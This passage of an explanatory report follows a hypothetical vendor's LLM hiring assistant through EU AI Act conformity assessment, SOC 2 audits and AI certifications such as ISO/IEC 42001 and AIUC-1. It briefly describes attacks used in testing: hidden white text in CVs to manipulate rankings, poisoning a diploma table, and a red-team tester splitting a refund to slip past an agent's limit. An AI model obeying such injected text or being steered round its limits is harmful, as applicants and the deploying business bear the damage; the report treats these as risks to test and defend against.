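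Odell must keep the technical file (including the instructions), the documentation of its quality management system and the declaration for ten years after the assistant goes on the market. If Odell sells this version until 2031, the safest course is to count the ten years from the last sale and keep everything until 2041. Its representative in the EU must also keep a copy of the file and the declaration.

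Vendors and buyers need to keep logs for only six months, unless another law provides otherwise. That may be too short for hiring. In France, a rejected applicant can sue up to five years after discovering discrimination, and by then the log of her ranking may no longer exist. But Odell can't keep everything indefinitely, because privacy law limits how long it may hold applicants' data. It must also delete the data on ethnic origin from its bias tests, so nobody will be able to recalculate the result of that comparison, which the file will still contain in 2041.

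### One finished standard, and several drafts

A vendor that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity once the European Commission cites that standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission explains that a public authority then has the burden of disproving compliance. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption covers only what is matched there.

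The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. They have finished the one on quality management, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July as the first to support the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October.

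The drafts that remained in October include prEN 18228 on risk management, prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18283 on bias, and the two parts of prEN 18229, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is already on sale, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) lists a Slovenian edition dated July 2026. Odell can buy and follow a draft, but doing so gives it no presumption of conformity, and the text may change.

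EN 18286 therefore helps Odell mainly with Article 17. If Odell follows it, an authority must presume that Odell's testing procedures are adequate, but need not presume that 5% is an appropriate limit or that the assistant stays below it. The international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, doesn't provide a presumption even for the procedures, because the European Commission considers its goals and definitions inconsistent with the Act's.

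EN 18286 was cited about three months after adoption. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the remaining standards by the end of August 2027 for vendors to rely on them when the high-risk duties begin. One case is weak evidence for a forecast, but Commission staff had been reviewing the drafts since at least February 2025, so the later standards may not be cited any faster.

Until then, Odell must use heading 7 of the technical file to describe in detail how it met each requirement and to list any other standards it used. *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* (adamleonsmith) suggests citing international standards, sector frameworks and emerging good practice as supporting evidence, but warns that a company doing so must justify its choices more rigorously. For wrongful rejections, Odell would cite its comparison with human recruiters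 as justification.

The July amendments also let some high-risk systems meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements without the missing standard. A system qualifies if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets that law's requirements. This will help makers of devices and installed software most. The Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover online services like Odell's browser-based assistant unless they are part of a device or installed software.

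The drafts may settle what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice, so they matter beyond the companies that buy them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting. It asked for public minutes and the names of the experts' employers. The European Commission replied to the Ombudsman that standard-setting is a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. It said it checks each standard against the law before citing it, but otherwise may not interfere in the technical content. It had earlier told the group that it holds no documents showing which organisations the experts belong to.

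The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review meaningful, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The complaint about who writes the drafts is harder to dismiss, because a Commission reviewer can notice that a standard omits human oversight but is less likely to notice that an error limit suits the companies whose staff proposed it.

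### Checking the file: internal control or a notified body

Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must put it through a conformity assessment. For most systems in Annex III, including all those for recruitment, Article 43 requires internal control, which means the vendor does the assessment itself. Under Annex VI, Odell verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical file to see whether the assistant meets the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. It doesn't have to send the file to anybody. If it later makes a substantial modification that was not planned for in the original assessment, it must repeat the procedure.

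On the other route, under Annex VII, a notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical file. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the vendor's don't satisfy it. It may also need access to the trained model, which a vendor in Odell's position would have to get from the developer. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and returns for periodic audits.

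Among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones can need a notified body. Even their vendors may choose internal control if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements on the system itself. The Commission can adopt common specifications when standards are missing. Internal control isn't available to these vendors yet because the only cited standard concerns the vendor's procedures. When the Commission cites the other standards, fewer biometric systems may get an outside assessment than the law would require today.

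Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own safety law, with the AI requirements added. If a medical device already needs a notified body, the same body can also assess the AI. Notified bodies designated under those laws must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the amendments' entry into force, by late January 2028. Some of these safety laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards, but for a product with high-risk AI, the manufacturer can now do this only if standards or common specifications also cover all the AI requirements.

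Orrick reports that the AI Office will be responsible for conformity assessments of the systems it alone supervises, with exceptions. The Commission's original proposal limited this role to systems that already needed an outside assessment. Under that limit, a model developer that launches its own tool for ranking applicants would do the assessment itself, as Odell does.

### Declaration, CE marking and registration

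If Odell is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the product and any standards Odell applied, and states that Odell issues it under its sole responsibility. Because the assistant processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the assistant complies with EU privacy law. If the declaration is false, Odell can't shift responsibility to the model's developer, although it may be able to recover money from the developer under their contract.

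Odell then adds the CE marking, which for software can be digital, for example on the login page. If a notified body has taken part, its four-digit number follows the letters. The assistant's marking has no number, so a buyer who knows this rule can tell that nobody outside Odell had to assess the assistant.

Finally, Odell registers itself and the assistant in an EU database. The entry includes the product's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the declaration and the instructions for use. Anyone can therefore look up the declared error rate of 3.1%, but not the test reports behind it. Providers register systems for policing, migration and border control in a section closed to the public, and systems for critical infrastructure in national registers. If the hospital in Lyon is a public authority, it must check that the assistant is in the database before using it, and register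 its own use.

### Should vendors assess themselves?

Under Article 43, nobody outside Odell has to look at its tests before the assistant starts ranking nurses. If Odell had treated the September result of 4.2% as a pass, it could have signed the same declaration and used the same CE marking. An honest mistake could also go unnoticed, such as including in the test applicants whose CVs the engineers had already used to adjust the instructions.

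Lawmakers explained in the recitals of the original Act that certifiers had little experience with AI outside products, and that it was appropriate to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". There are also other reasons to limit it. A vendor knows its product better than an outside assessor does, and an outside assessment costs money and delays sales, which hurts small companies most. Language models also change so often that a developer might retire a version before a notified body finished assessing it.

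Outside assessment can also fail. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A notified body that read Odell's file but never ran the assistant could be fooled in much the same way.

The choice also has a precedent. Unlike the EU's data protection rules, the AI Act draws on European product safety law, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains. Under that law, many toy makers assess their own toys. But their standards include physical tests. For example, a toy fails if a loose part fits inside a small cylinder, which shows that the part could choke a toddler, and the result is the same whoever does the test. Odell chose its own limit, test cases and rule for handling uncertainty, so its self-assessment requires far more trust than a toy maker's.

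In 2021 the EU's two data protection bodies asked lawmakers to require outside assessment for high-risk AI in general. The obvious reason is the vendor's conflict of interest, since Odell loses sales every month it spends fixing the assistant. The Act addresses this by letting authorities step in after the sale. They can demand the file, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for a technical test if the documents aren't enough. But somebody has to suspect a problem first, and a faulty score is harder to notice than a broken toy, because a nurse whose application scored 33 learns only that the hospital chose someone else.

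For recruitment, the critics have the stronger argument. A notified body couldn't say whether 5% was the right limit, because no standard sets one, but it could check that Odell chose the limit in advance and then rerun the test on job applications of its own. That would catch careless and dishonest results, and would cost far less than a full examination of the model. Capacity is still a serious objection, because requiring outside assessment of every Annex III system in December 2027 could simply have produced a queue.

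Under Article 43, the Commission can require notified bodies to assess other Annex III systems without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough assessors. The Commission will have little evidence about internal control unless national authorities start requesting technical files and repeating some of the tests.

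## Taking a language model product through a SOC 2 examination

The AI Act lets Odell assess its own ranking assistant, but a SOC 2 report requires an independent accountant (the auditor) to check whether Odell runs its systems as it has promised. Those promises can include testing its products before release. Suppose the hospital in Lyon asks for a Type 2 report, and Odell arranges one covering October 2026 through September 2027.

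Much of the work comes before the auditor tests anything. Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2* estimates that a company needs 8 to 14 months to get its first Type 2 report, including about four weeks to find the gaps in its controls and another twelve to close them. The audit firm Schellman compares the search for gaps, an optional step called a readiness assessment, to a practice test.

### Choosing the categories and drawing the boundary

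Odell first decides which of the five categories the report will cover. Security has 33 criteria, availability adds three, confidentiality two, processing integrity five and privacy 18. Odell picks security, confidentiality and processing integrity. It leaves out availability because a recruiter can wait an hour for a ranking. It omits privacy because the hospital collects the applications and deals with the applicants itself.

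For a language model product, processing integrity is the most important category. Without it, the auditor would still check who can change the assistant's instructions, but would have little reason to ask whether every application gets a score or what the score is supposed to mean. Odell is also most likely to fail in this category, which makes it tempting to leave out. A company can add categories later. Crowe's *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report* advises companies to reconsider the scope of their reports, since examinations take a lot of time and money and the reports should be useful to their readers.

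Next, Odell draws the system boundary, which determines what the auditor examines. For the ranking assistant, the boundary should include the recruiters' screens, the software that extracts text from CVs, the instructions to the model, the database of scores, the tool that runs the release tests, and the people who look after these components. A company that adds an AI feature to an older product can easily leave the old boundary in place. If Odell's report covered only the support chatbot, the hospital would receive a genuine SOC 2 report with no information about the assistant.

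EY's *13th annual SOC reporting conference highlights* sensibly lists taking inventory of a company's AI and defining the boundaries of its systems before the risk assessment. A diagram of where data goes also helps, and the AICPA's 2022 guidance expects accurate ones, according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*. Odell's diagram would show each CV going from the hospital to Odell's servers and then, as text, to the model's developer, with copies left in the logs.

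Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026) also recommends listing the AI tools employees use. If an engineer pastes a CV into a public chatbot to find out why the assistant misread it, the applicant's data has left the system, and a diagram of the product wouldn't show that.

### The system description and management's assertion

Odell then writes the system description, which makes up much of the finished report. Under criteria from 2018, it covers Odell's services, its main promises to customers, the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data involved, the controls, and any serious incidents. A Type 2 description also covers significant changes during the period. If Odell replaced the language model in May 2027, the hospital should find that in the description. KSM's *What's new with SOC 2* explains that the 2022 guidance didn't change these criteria but clarified some disclosures, including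 those about how a company assesses its risks.

Odell should take most care over the promises, because the auditor judges the controls against them. It could promise that every uploaded application gets a score or goes to a recruiter, and that the assistant wrongly rejects at most 5% of qualified applicants. The auditor could check these promises, and the hospital could complain if Odell broke them. A promise that the assistant "supports efficient recruitment" would be so vague that Odell could hardly break it. A specific description would also be hard to confuse with the template reports that an audit director describes in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, which are identical except for the client's logo.

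The description also lists what customers must do themselves, and the auditor's opinion assumes that they do it. For example, Odell can't close a departed recruiter's account unless the hospital reports that she has left.

Odell's management signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls are suitably designed and worked throughout the period. SOC 2 is an assertion-based examination, as Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* explains, so the auditor gives an opinion on matters that management has already vouched for. The managers need their own grounds for signing. If they know that engineers skipped tests in March, they can't leave it for the auditor to find.

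### Carving out the model's developer, or including it

Odell can't keep applicants' CVs confidential if the model's developer leaks them. In SOC 2, a supplier is a "subservice organisation" if the company needs that supplier's controls to keep its own promises. The developer and the cloud company that runs Odell's servers are both subservice organisations.

Under the carve-out method, Odell's description covers what the developer does and which controls Odell expects the developer to have, but the auditor doesn't test those controls. Under the inclusive method, the description includes the developer's relevant controls, the developer's management signs its own assertion, and the auditor tests those controls along with Odell's.

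Inclusion would give the hospital more information, but the developer would have to let Odell's auditor examine its controls. A developer with thousands of business customers can't do that for each of them, so carve-out is the normal choice. METR's auditor carved out Amazon Web Services.

Odell might expect the developer to restrict its staff's access to the text Odell sends, delete that text within 30 days, not train on it, and keep each named version of the model unchanged until retirement. Odell has to check that this happens, usually by reading the developer's SOC 2 report. That report may well cover access and deletion but not whether versions stay fixed, especially if the developer left out processing integrity. The developer may also have carved its cloud company out of its report, so anyone who wanted to trace a nurse's CV through every company that handles it would need at least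 three reports.

Carving out the developer also does not address the model's quality. If the assistant depends on the model reading French diplomas correctly, Odell can list that as an expectation of the developer, but the developer has probably never promised it. Odell has to address that risk itself by testing the finished product.

### How the auditor tests a control

Auditors gather evidence by inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance. Take Odell's rule that only four engineers may change the assistant's instructions:

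- **Inquiry:** The auditor asks the head of engineering how the rule works.
- **Observation:** The auditor watches a fifth engineer try to make a change and get an error message.
- **Inspection:** The auditor compares the list of people who have access with the staff records.
- **Reperformance:** The auditor repeats Odell's quarterly review of access and checks that it gives the same result.

Inquiry alone isn't enough to show that a control works, because people can sincerely describe a procedure that nobody follows.

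Language models make reperformance harder. An auditor who tries to rerun a release test from last December might get slightly different answers, or might find that the developer has retired the model. But if Odell saved the model's answers, the auditor can still recount the wrongful rejections and compare the total with Odell's. This check would expose a false or careless count, but not a badly designed test.

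When people carry out a control many times, the auditor tests a sample of those instances. One test may be enough for a control that software enforces, provided other evidence shows that nobody altered the software during the period. If a control didn't work as described in a tested instance, the auditor reports that instance as an exception.

The auditor then gives one of four opinions. An unmodified opinion is favourable. A qualified opinion is favourable except for a specified problem, and an adverse opinion means the problems are serious and widespread. If the auditor can't get enough evidence to form an opinion, the report contains a disclaimer.

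### Applying criteria that name no AI test

The current criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA revised their points of focus in 2022. They include no AI tests, such as benchmarks, red-teaming exercises or comparisons between groups of applicants, and they set no limit on errors. The auditor doesn't have to assess whether the criteria suit a language model, because under the profession's standards, criteria from the AICPA's designated committee count as suitable by definition (AICPA, *Trust Services Criteria*, 2020).

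A company's controls don't have to address every point of focus, as long as they materially meet the criteria. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* is more accurate on this than Wolf & Company, which describes the 2022 revisions to these points as new control requirements.

Odell therefore has to work out what the general criteria mean for its products. The controls below are typical of what a company like Odell might choose.

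| Criteria | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CC3, risk assessment | Odell reviews each product's risks twice a year and before it changes models | A dated list of risks, including hidden text in CVs, with a person responsible for each |
| CC4, monitoring of controls | Somebody outside the engineering team checks ten releases every quarter | Her notes, and the faults she reported to management |
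| CC6, access | Only four engineers can change the instructions or open applicants' files | The access list, and proof that an engineer lost access on his last day |
| CC7, detection and incidents | An alarm goes off if the share of applications below the cut-off jumps | An alarm from May, with the record of who investigated it and what they found |
| CC8, change management | No change goes live without a passed evaluation and a second person's approval | The test result and approval for each change |
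| CC9, suppliers | Odell reviews the developer's SOC 2 report and contract every year | Odell's notes on the exceptions in that report |
| PI1, processing integrity | Every uploaded application gets a score or goes to a recruiter | Daily counts of applications received, scored and passed on |
| C1, confidentiality | Odell deletes a hospital's files 90 days after the contract ends | The deletion log, and the developer's terms on keeping text |
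| P1 to P8, privacy (if Odell added the category) | Odell answers applicants' requests to see or correct their data within ten days | The requests, with the dates of the answers |

Some of these criteria are easy to misread. The "evaluations" that CC4 requires are checks on the company's controls, so a model's benchmark score doesn't count as one. The "vendors" in CC9 are a company's suppliers, which in this case means the model's developer, not Odell itself. The incident criteria in CC7 focus on security events, and it isn't a security breach when an assistant gradually starts to mark down Romanian diplomas. Odell should define a serious ranking error as an incident in its own procedures. Otherwise, the staff who receive the alert may close the case because they find no attack.

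Hidden text in a CV shows how much the auditor has to interpret the criteria. The text is a threat from outside the system, which suggests CC6. CC6 also covers malicious software, but a sentence in white letters isn't software. If the defence is to spot odd documents and send them to a recruiter, CC7 fits better. The access criterion, CC6.1, also needs interpretation. SOC2Auditors' *SOC 2 for AI companies* applies it to training datasets, but Odell has none. The closest equivalents are the documents that the support chatbot consults and the ranking assistant's table of foreign diplomas. Anyone who could edit that table could raise or lower the ranking of every nurse from a particular country.

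Processing integrity is easier to apply to payroll than to ranking. If somebody works 40 hours at €20 an hour, the software must calculate €800, and an auditor can check the sum. A nurse's score cannot be checked this way, so "accurate" processing has no meaning for the assistant until Odell specifies how it should score nurses. PI1 requires a company to define its data and specify its product, so Odell could specify that a licensed nurse who meets the written requirements should score above the cut-off.

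Specialists disagree about whether fairness belongs in SOC 2. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* recommends, under the heading of bias and fairness, procedures against corrupted inputs and drift, the gradual worsening of a model's results. It suggests controlling access to the model's code and data, monitoring the model's behaviour, recording every version and securing the infrastructure. These controls are worth having, but none of them compares the model's results across groups of applicants.

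The website State of AI says fairness falls outside SOC 2, because auditors check whether a company tested for bias but not whether the results were fair. It quotes the audit firm Linford & Co, which thinks auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around AI but not on its output. That describes ordinary practice well, but it is a little too sweeping when a company has promised a particular error rate, because an auditor can at least judge whether the company's tests could support the promise.

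### Two missing results in a sample of 25

Odell's main control over testing requires every model, prompt or retrieval change to pass an evaluation and get a second person's approval before it goes live. The prompt is the instructions that Odell sends to the model, and retrieval is the search that picks which documents the support chatbot reads before it answers. Odell requires a second person because, as Wolf & Company explains, the 2022 points of focus discourage people from approving or testing their own work.

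Odell has to define a retrieval change carefully, because online shops add documents to the chatbot's collection every day and testing each one would be impractical. Odell decides that the control covers changes to the search itself but not added documents, such as a shop's new returns policy.

Odell's records list 120 changes during the period. The auditor first has to check that the list is complete, because a change that bypassed the procedure wouldn't be on it. If engineers can edit the instructions on a settings page, they may leave no record in the system that tracks code changes. And if Odell's software requests the developer's "latest" model instead of a named version, the developer can replace the model without anyone at Odell changing anything. To find such changes, the auditor can compare the list with a log of what the servers ran. The AICPA proposed changes to its attestation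 standards in 2026, and Bright Defense thinks they could lead auditors to pay more attention to whether such evidence is complete and reliable.

The auditor picks 25 of the 120 changes at random. All 25 have an approval, but two have no evaluation result. The report might describe this as follows:

| Control | Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No model, prompt or retrieval change goes live without a passed evaluation and a second person's approval | Inspected the evaluation result and the approval for 25 of 120 changes | Exception: for 2 of the 25 changes, Odell had no evaluation result from before release |

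Odell may add an explanation to the report, but the auditor's opinion doesn't cover it. Running the two tests now wouldn't remove the exception. A pass in October might show that the changes did no harm, but the control was supposed to stop a harmful change before release.

Two out of 25 is 8%, which suggests about ten untested changes among the 120. But the sample is small, and at the usual 95% confidence level it is consistent with any number from 2 to 29. A sample with no untested changes would also have been weak evidence that all 120 were tested, because if ten lacked results, a random sample of 25 would miss all ten about 9% of the time.

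The auditor has to judge whether Odell still met CC8.1, the criterion on changes, well enough to keep its promises, because there is no fixed number of exceptions that changes the opinion. The judgment depends on what the two changes were, why the results are missing and whether another control would have caught a bad change.

Suppose one change corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions and the other reworded a heading in the explanations. Odell also runs 200 reference applications through the live assistant every Monday, and the scores stayed the same after both changes. The auditor could reasonably conclude that Odell met CC8.1. The opinion would then be unmodified, but the report would still list the exception, and the hospital could see it there.

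Now suppose that one of the changes switched the assistant to a new model, that an engineer skipped the test to meet a deadline, and that Odell has no Monday check. The auditor looks at 25 more changes and finds three more without test results. Because five of the 50 changes were untested and Odell has no other way to catch a bad one, the auditor would probably qualify the opinion, making it favourable except for the testing of changes. If Odell's access and incident controls had also failed, the opinion could be adverse. If Odell had lost most of its records for the year, the auditor might have to disclaim an opinion.

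To prevent a repeat, Odell updates its release software to block any change without a stored passing result. The next auditor can test this control directly instead of relying on another sample.

### A control that works perfectly with the wrong pass mark

In the next period, from October 2027 to September 2028, the auditor finds no exceptions. Every change has a passing evaluation result and an approval, including one that made the assistant much worse.

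Odell tests only major versions on its 1,000 assessed applications, to keep them out of development, and tests routine releases on 50 other qualified applicants. The engineers set the limit for routine releases at ten wrongful rejections out of 50, or 20%, because the model's answers vary between runs and a stricter limit kept blocking harmless changes.

In March 2028 an engineer rewords the instructions, and the true rate of wrongful rejections rises from 3.1% to 12%. The release test produces six wrongful rejections in 50, which counts as a pass, and a colleague approves the change. An assistant with a 12% error rate would pass that test about 97% of the time. If 2,000 qualified nurses apply over the following year, the assistant will wrongly reject about 240 of them instead of 62. The auditor inspects the record of the change, sees a pass and an approval, and correctly notes no exception.

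The auditor could object to the control's design, which the opinion also covers, but can judge the design only against what Odell has promised. A limit of 20% doesn't contradict a promise to support efficient recruitment. But if Odell has promised to wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants, this release test can't support the promise, and a competent auditor should notice.

The AI Act could help here, because the instructions for use that it requires give every buyer the 3.1% figure. An auditor who reads them could ask why Odell doesn't include that figure among its promises, and why its release test allows more than six times as many errors.

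### The draft criteria of October 2026

In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft of new Trust Services Criteria. According to Umesh, it reorganises the criteria, merges those that overlap, drops some, adds requirements in areas that need more attention and makes the wording more consistent. Before the draft appeared, KPMG wrote in *The future of SOC reporting* that it expected criteria specific to SOC 2 and SOC 3, whereas the current set is also used for other examinations, such as those of manufacturers' supply chains.

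The new points of focus cover seven AI topics. The topics in the table are the ones Umesh reports, and the examples are invented.

| Topic in the draft | What Odell could show its auditor | What Odell or its auditor would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | The name of a manager who can stop a release, and one that she stopped | How much she needs to know about testing |
| Model monitoring | A monthly chart of error rates | How far the rate may rise before Odell must act |
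| Prompt manipulation | Results of tests with hidden text in CVs | Which attacks to try, and how many may succeed |
| Data poisoning | A second person's approval for each edit to the diploma table | How to check data that only the developer can see |
| Disclosure of AI-generated output | A label on every explanation | How prominent the label should be |
| Management of training data | The developer's outline of its training data | How much to expect from a company that trains no models |
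| Automated decisions | Recruiters' checks on some low-scoring applications | How many wrongful rejections are too many |

Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material in the data a model learns from or, under a broader definition, the data it consults. For Odell, someone could edit the diploma table to make a real nursing school look unrecognised.

The AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group is taking comments on the proposed criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, and companies could adopt them earlier. Schellman expects the final version in 2027 but warns that the text may still change, so Odell would be unwise to rewrite its controls yet.

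If the new criteria's start date refers to the period a report covers, Odell's examination for October 2027 to September 2028 falls outside them by three months. Unless Odell adopted them early, its first report under them would cover October 2028 to September 2029 and come out in late 2029, about two years after the high-risk duties begin. If the date refers to when the auditor starts work, the new criteria could apply a year sooner.

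### The November draft on system descriptions

In November 2026 the AICPA opened a second consultation, on proposed updates to the criteria for describing a service organisation's information system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). These description criteria determine what a company must disclose about its system.

Better descriptions might help buyers of AI products as much as better controls. The 2018 criteria require Odell to describe its software, but they don't specifically require it to name the language model, give the version or explain how the score affects an applicant. Odell could call the assistant "a cloud-based recruitment platform" and mention the model's developer only in a list of suppliers. An auditor might object, because a description must not leave out what readers need to know, but how much they need to know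 about a model is a matter of judgement. If the revised criteria required these facts, the hospital could learn from the report which model scored its nurses and whether Odell replaced it during the year.

### How much auditors would still have to improvise

Auditors have had to decide for themselves how the general criteria apply to AI. One could treat hidden text as an access issue, another could treat it as a detection issue, and a third could overlook it. KPMG still planned to address the basic question of when AI is relevant to an examination.

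The October draft addresses part of this complaint. All auditors would have the same list of AI risks, and a company that had never thought about prompt manipulation would probably have to explain why. But the AI topics are points of focus, so unless the AICPA changes how these work, a company could still skip one and meet the criteria by other means. Auditors would also need people who can recognise a bad evaluation, a skill that new criteria can't supply. KPMG lists the audit team's skills among the matters that AI affects.

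The draft would also let companies choose their own pass marks. The AICPA could hardly set one error limit for payroll software, chatbots and systems that rank nurses, but it could require each company to disclose its limit, its reason for choosing it and the measured result. Without that disclosure, Odell could pass an examination under the new criteria without changing its 20% release test, unless the auditor asked about the errors that model monitoring had found. The AICPA is also backing a separate certification for AI risk (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*), so it may not expect the revised criteria to cover AI risk on their own.

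## AI-specific certificates added to SOC 2

If a buyer still has questions about Odell's AI after reading its SOC 2 report, Odell can add a second certificate or report. The three main schemes below cover different things, so one can't replace another.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup |
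| What it judges | How a company manages AI | A set of controls | Controls and the product's behaviour |
| Tests of the product | The company chooses its own | The company chooses its own | Red-teaming every quarter |
| Who checks | A certification body | The vendor, a certification body or an accountant | AIUC attacks the product, and an audit firm checks the controls |
| How long it lasts | Three years, with yearly visits | A year for a self-assessment, otherwise as long as the certificate or report it accompanies | A year |
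| Who has used it | Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, UiPath | Vendors listed in a public registry | KPMG, UiPath, BlackLine |

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which a company manages its AI. A company that follows the standard decides which products and departments the management system covers, lists the risks and assesses how its AI could affect people. It then reviews 38 reference controls and explains which ones it applies. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems.

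ISO publishes ISO/IEC 42001 but does not certify companies. A certification body audits a company in two stages, first reviewing its documents and then checking whether staff follow them. The certification body must follow a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO says should make audits consistent and credible. The American accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that received its own accreditation in May 2025. The reference sheet *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the certified companies.

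ISO/IEC 42001 goes beyond SOC 2 by requiring a company to assess how its AI system could affect people. A SOC 2 auditor compares Odell's controls with its promises to customers, and the nurses who apply to the hospital in Lyon are not Odell's customers. Under the standard, Odell has to document how the ranking assistant could affect those nurses, including particular groups of them, and use the findings in its risk assessment.

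But the standard sets no limit on how often a product may fail. Odell's release test allows ten wrongful rejections in 50. A certification auditor would find the risk on Odell's list, along with a test, a limit, a result and an approval, and might well be satisfied. Odell could therefore hold a valid certificate in the spring of 2028 while its assistant wrongly rejected 12% of qualified nurses. A good auditor might ask why Odell set such a loose limit on a harm it calls serious, but couldn't cite a clause that requires a stricter one.

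A buyer should also read the certificate's scope. Odell could certify only the department that makes the chatbot. The developer's certificate concerns how the developer manages AI, so it doesn't cover what Odell does with the model. A certificate is usually a page or two long, with the company's name, the scope and the dates. A Type 2 SOC 2 report is much longer and includes every exception.

### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

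The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), whose older checklist for cloud services is widely used, released the AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 areas, such as access, data protection and supply chains. For each objective, it indicates whether responsibility falls to the company that trains the model, the company that builds an application on it or the customer that uses the application. That division suits Odell, which would have to account for the application and show how it checks on the model's developer.

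STAR for AI is the Alliance's programme for showing that a vendor follows the matrix. It offers three routes:

- **Self-assessment:** Odell answers a questionnaire based on the matrix and publishes the answers.
- **Certification:** A certification body is involved, and the vendor builds on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.
- **Attestation:** An accountant adds the matrix to a SOC 2 examination and reports on both.

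The last route gives buyers the most detail. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023) shows how it works with the older cloud checklist, whose controls become additional criteria in an ordinary SOC 2 report. The accountant tests these controls like the others and lists any exceptions. For Odell, this would settle some questions that the general SOC 2 criteria leave to the auditor, because an auditor working from the matrix has to consider attempts to manipulate a model, such as hidden text in CVs.

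The matrix doesn't solve the problem of pass marks. An accountant could confirm that Odell tests for hidden text before each release and reviews the results, even if Odell had decided to tolerate one in five attacks succeeding.

Vendors on all three routes appear in the same public registry. The registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and, since June 2026, AIUC-1 certifications (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). A listing may therefore represent months of auditing or a questionnaire that the vendor filled in itself, and a buyer has to open the entry to find out which.

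### AIUC-1 and attacks on the product

AIUC-1, launched in 2025, is the only one of the three that requires outside testers to attack the product. It applies to AI agents, which are systems that can choose and carry out actions as well as produce text. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six domains: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* adds that some of the requirements are optional.

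Schellman says an assessment takes most organisations four to eight weeks. The vendor first chooses which agents to include, typically starting with the riskiest. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the safeguards and help the vendor close them. AIUC carries out the technical tests, while a separate audit firm examines policies, procedures and other evidence. BSI, a British certification body, calls its part the "Operational Controls Audit". AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the audit firm returns every year. Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor in February, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. KPMG was the first Big Four accounting firm to receive a certificate.

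Suppose Odell lets the support chatbot issue refunds of up to €50 by itself. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* discusses almost the same case, in response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The vendor shows that the agent can use only approved tools, within limits on the number or value of transactions, and that it records each use. Requiring a person to approve sensitive actions is a supplemental control. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data or make decisions outside its job.

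At Odell, the tester might ask for a refund of €140, be told it's too much, and then ask for it in three parts. A limit on each refund wouldn't stop this, but a daily limit for each customer would. SOC 2 and ISO auditors wouldn't normally run this test. AIUC also insists on examining the whole configured system, including its instructions, tools and permissions.

The notes to the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, which features AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a guest from Schellman, argue that these tests can't become a formality because an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or doesn't. Mindgard says there are over 5,000 scenarios.

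A clean result covers only the attacks that the testers tried. If three attacks in 5,000 worked, somebody would have to decide whether that was acceptable. AIUC recommends recording the acceptance criteria, the findings and the remaining risk, and leaves the organisation that deploys the agent to decide whether to accept that risk. A shop should therefore ask for the results as well as the certificate.

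Some controls may not require testing. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists two in the society domain that a vendor can meet by implementing "or documenting" guardrails against misuse. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to ask what testing supports the society and safety domains. The two society controls concern cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, not unfair hiring, which the hospital might also expect "society" to cover.

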